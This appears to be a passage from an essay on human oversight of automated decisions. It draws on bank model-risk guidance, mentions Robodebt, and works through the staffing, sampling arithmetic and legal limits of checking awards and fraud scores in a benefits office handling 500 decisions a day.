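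These experts must know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A validator who finds a serious flaw but can't get anyone to fix it does not provide effective challenge.

Suppose a bank uses a trained model to predict which borrowers will default. The developers choose the data and test the model. Loan officers use it, learn its limits and report results that surprise them. Validators check whether the design and assumptions make sense, normally before the bank first uses the model. They also compare its predictions with what later happens. If the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 350 do, the validators have reason to question it, even though no single loan file would show the problem. Internal auditors check whether the validators do this work rigorously, but don't repeat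 it themselves.

Each person in this arrangement needs only part of the knowledge, so the loan officer doesn't read code and the validator doesn't meet the borrower. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and compare its results with real outcomes.

The guidance is a much weaker model for legislation than for organising the work. The regulators say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the 2011 text discussed in detail separate reporting lines, pay practices and explicit authority to challenge developers.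 The new text says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it. That allows a small team to do good work without a separate department, but it gives an outsider fewer signs of independence to look for.

The guidance is also narrow in scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, says that the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, as well as simple arithmetic and rule-based software that does not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

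A benefits office that copied this definition would validate its fraud model but not the formula it uses to calculate everyone's payments. The definition would also have excluded Robodebt's averaging rule, which was simple arithmetic. The guidance also defines the risk by its financial consequences, and a bank may lose very little by wrongly refusing one good borrower. A public office would have to count the harm to the person as well.

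Ideas could also come from outside banking. *Humans in the Loop* draws on the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have long had to decide what they can expect people working with complex machines to do.

### A benefits office with 500 decisions a day

Suppose an office makes 500 decisions a day. A rule-based program calculates each award, and a trained model gives each claimant a fraud score. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to find the original records and work out an award from the statute, recalculating every award would take about 167 hours a day. That is full-time work for 21 reviewers, and it would not check the fraud scores.

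With six full-time staff, the office could instead divide 48 hours a day like this:

| Work | Cases a day | Hours a day | What it is most likely to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a random sample of awards | 24 | 8 | Coding and specification errors that affect many people |
| Recalculate awards with warning signs, such as £0 for someone with a small job | 24 | 8 | Large input errors |
| Review every high fraud score, using evidence from outside the model | 16 | 16 | Wrong suspicions about individual claimants |
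| Investigate random claimants, whatever their score | 8 | 8 | Fraud that the model misses and groups that it wrongly suspects |
| Specialist audit by a programmer and a benefits lawyer | – | 8 | Rare faults in the code and differences between the code and the statute |

The random sample is very good at finding widespread errors. If the program uses the wrong earnings threshold and underpays 30 per cent of claimants, the chance that none of them appears among the first day's 24 cases is 0.7²⁴, or about one in 5,000. Once a reviewer finds the error, the office can correct the program and recalculate earlier awards, including those outside the sample.

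Rare errors take much longer to find. By the sampling formula given earlier, an office needs to check 2,995 awards for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects one in 1,000. At 24 checks a day, that takes 125 working days, during which the office makes 62,500 decisions and gets about 60 of them wrong. The specialists may find such an error sooner by testing cases on either side of each threshold and inspecting every change to the program.

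Sampling rarely catches an isolated typing mistake, because any one award has less than a 5 per cent chance of selection. Suppose clerks make five such mistakes a day, three large and two small. The warning signs might pick out all three large ones, such as earnings of £600 instead of £60. But if a clerk types £66 instead of £60, the claimant loses £3 a week and nothing looks odd. Over a year of 250 working days, about 475 of the 500 small mistakes would go unnoticed.

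Reviewers need more time per case for fraud scores. If 16 claimants a day score about 0.8 and the scores match real frequencies, roughly three of the 16 are honest. A reviewer with an hour for each could telephone the claimant, ask for bank statements and check the post log. If reviewers recognised 60 per cent of the honest claimants, about 320 honest people a year would still lose their payments. The true figure might be much better or worse, and the random investigations would help the office estimate it. They would also intrude on people nobody suspects, so the law would have to authorise them and limit their number.

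The office could measure how well its award checks catch errors by adding two seeded errors a day to the 48 awards that staff recalculate. This would take another 40 minutes a day and produce 100 test results in ten weeks. Handling complaints would also take staff time.

Under this plan, at least 428 of the 500 decisions would go out each day without anyone looking at the file. Data protection law would treat these as solely automated, so an office in the EU would need an exception to Article 22, most likely a specific law. The office could instead divide the same 48 hours equally among all the files, which would give a person just under six minutes to look at each one. That would fit more easily with the present rules on human involvement, but would leave too little time for a recalculation from the original records. A legislature that wanted fewer wrong awards could authorise automatic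 payment of the benefit on condition that the office carries out the sampling, audits and tests, and recalculates any award that a claimant disputes.

Some errors would go undetected even if the office followed the whole plan. If an employer issues a payslip with the wrong figure, a recalculation from it will confirm the wrong award. An honest claimant may have no documents that explain a suspicious pattern. If the office's lawyer, programmers and reviewers all misread the same exemption in the statute, their calculations will agree with the program every time. The mistake may be discovered only when a claimant appeals and a tribunal reads the statute differently.
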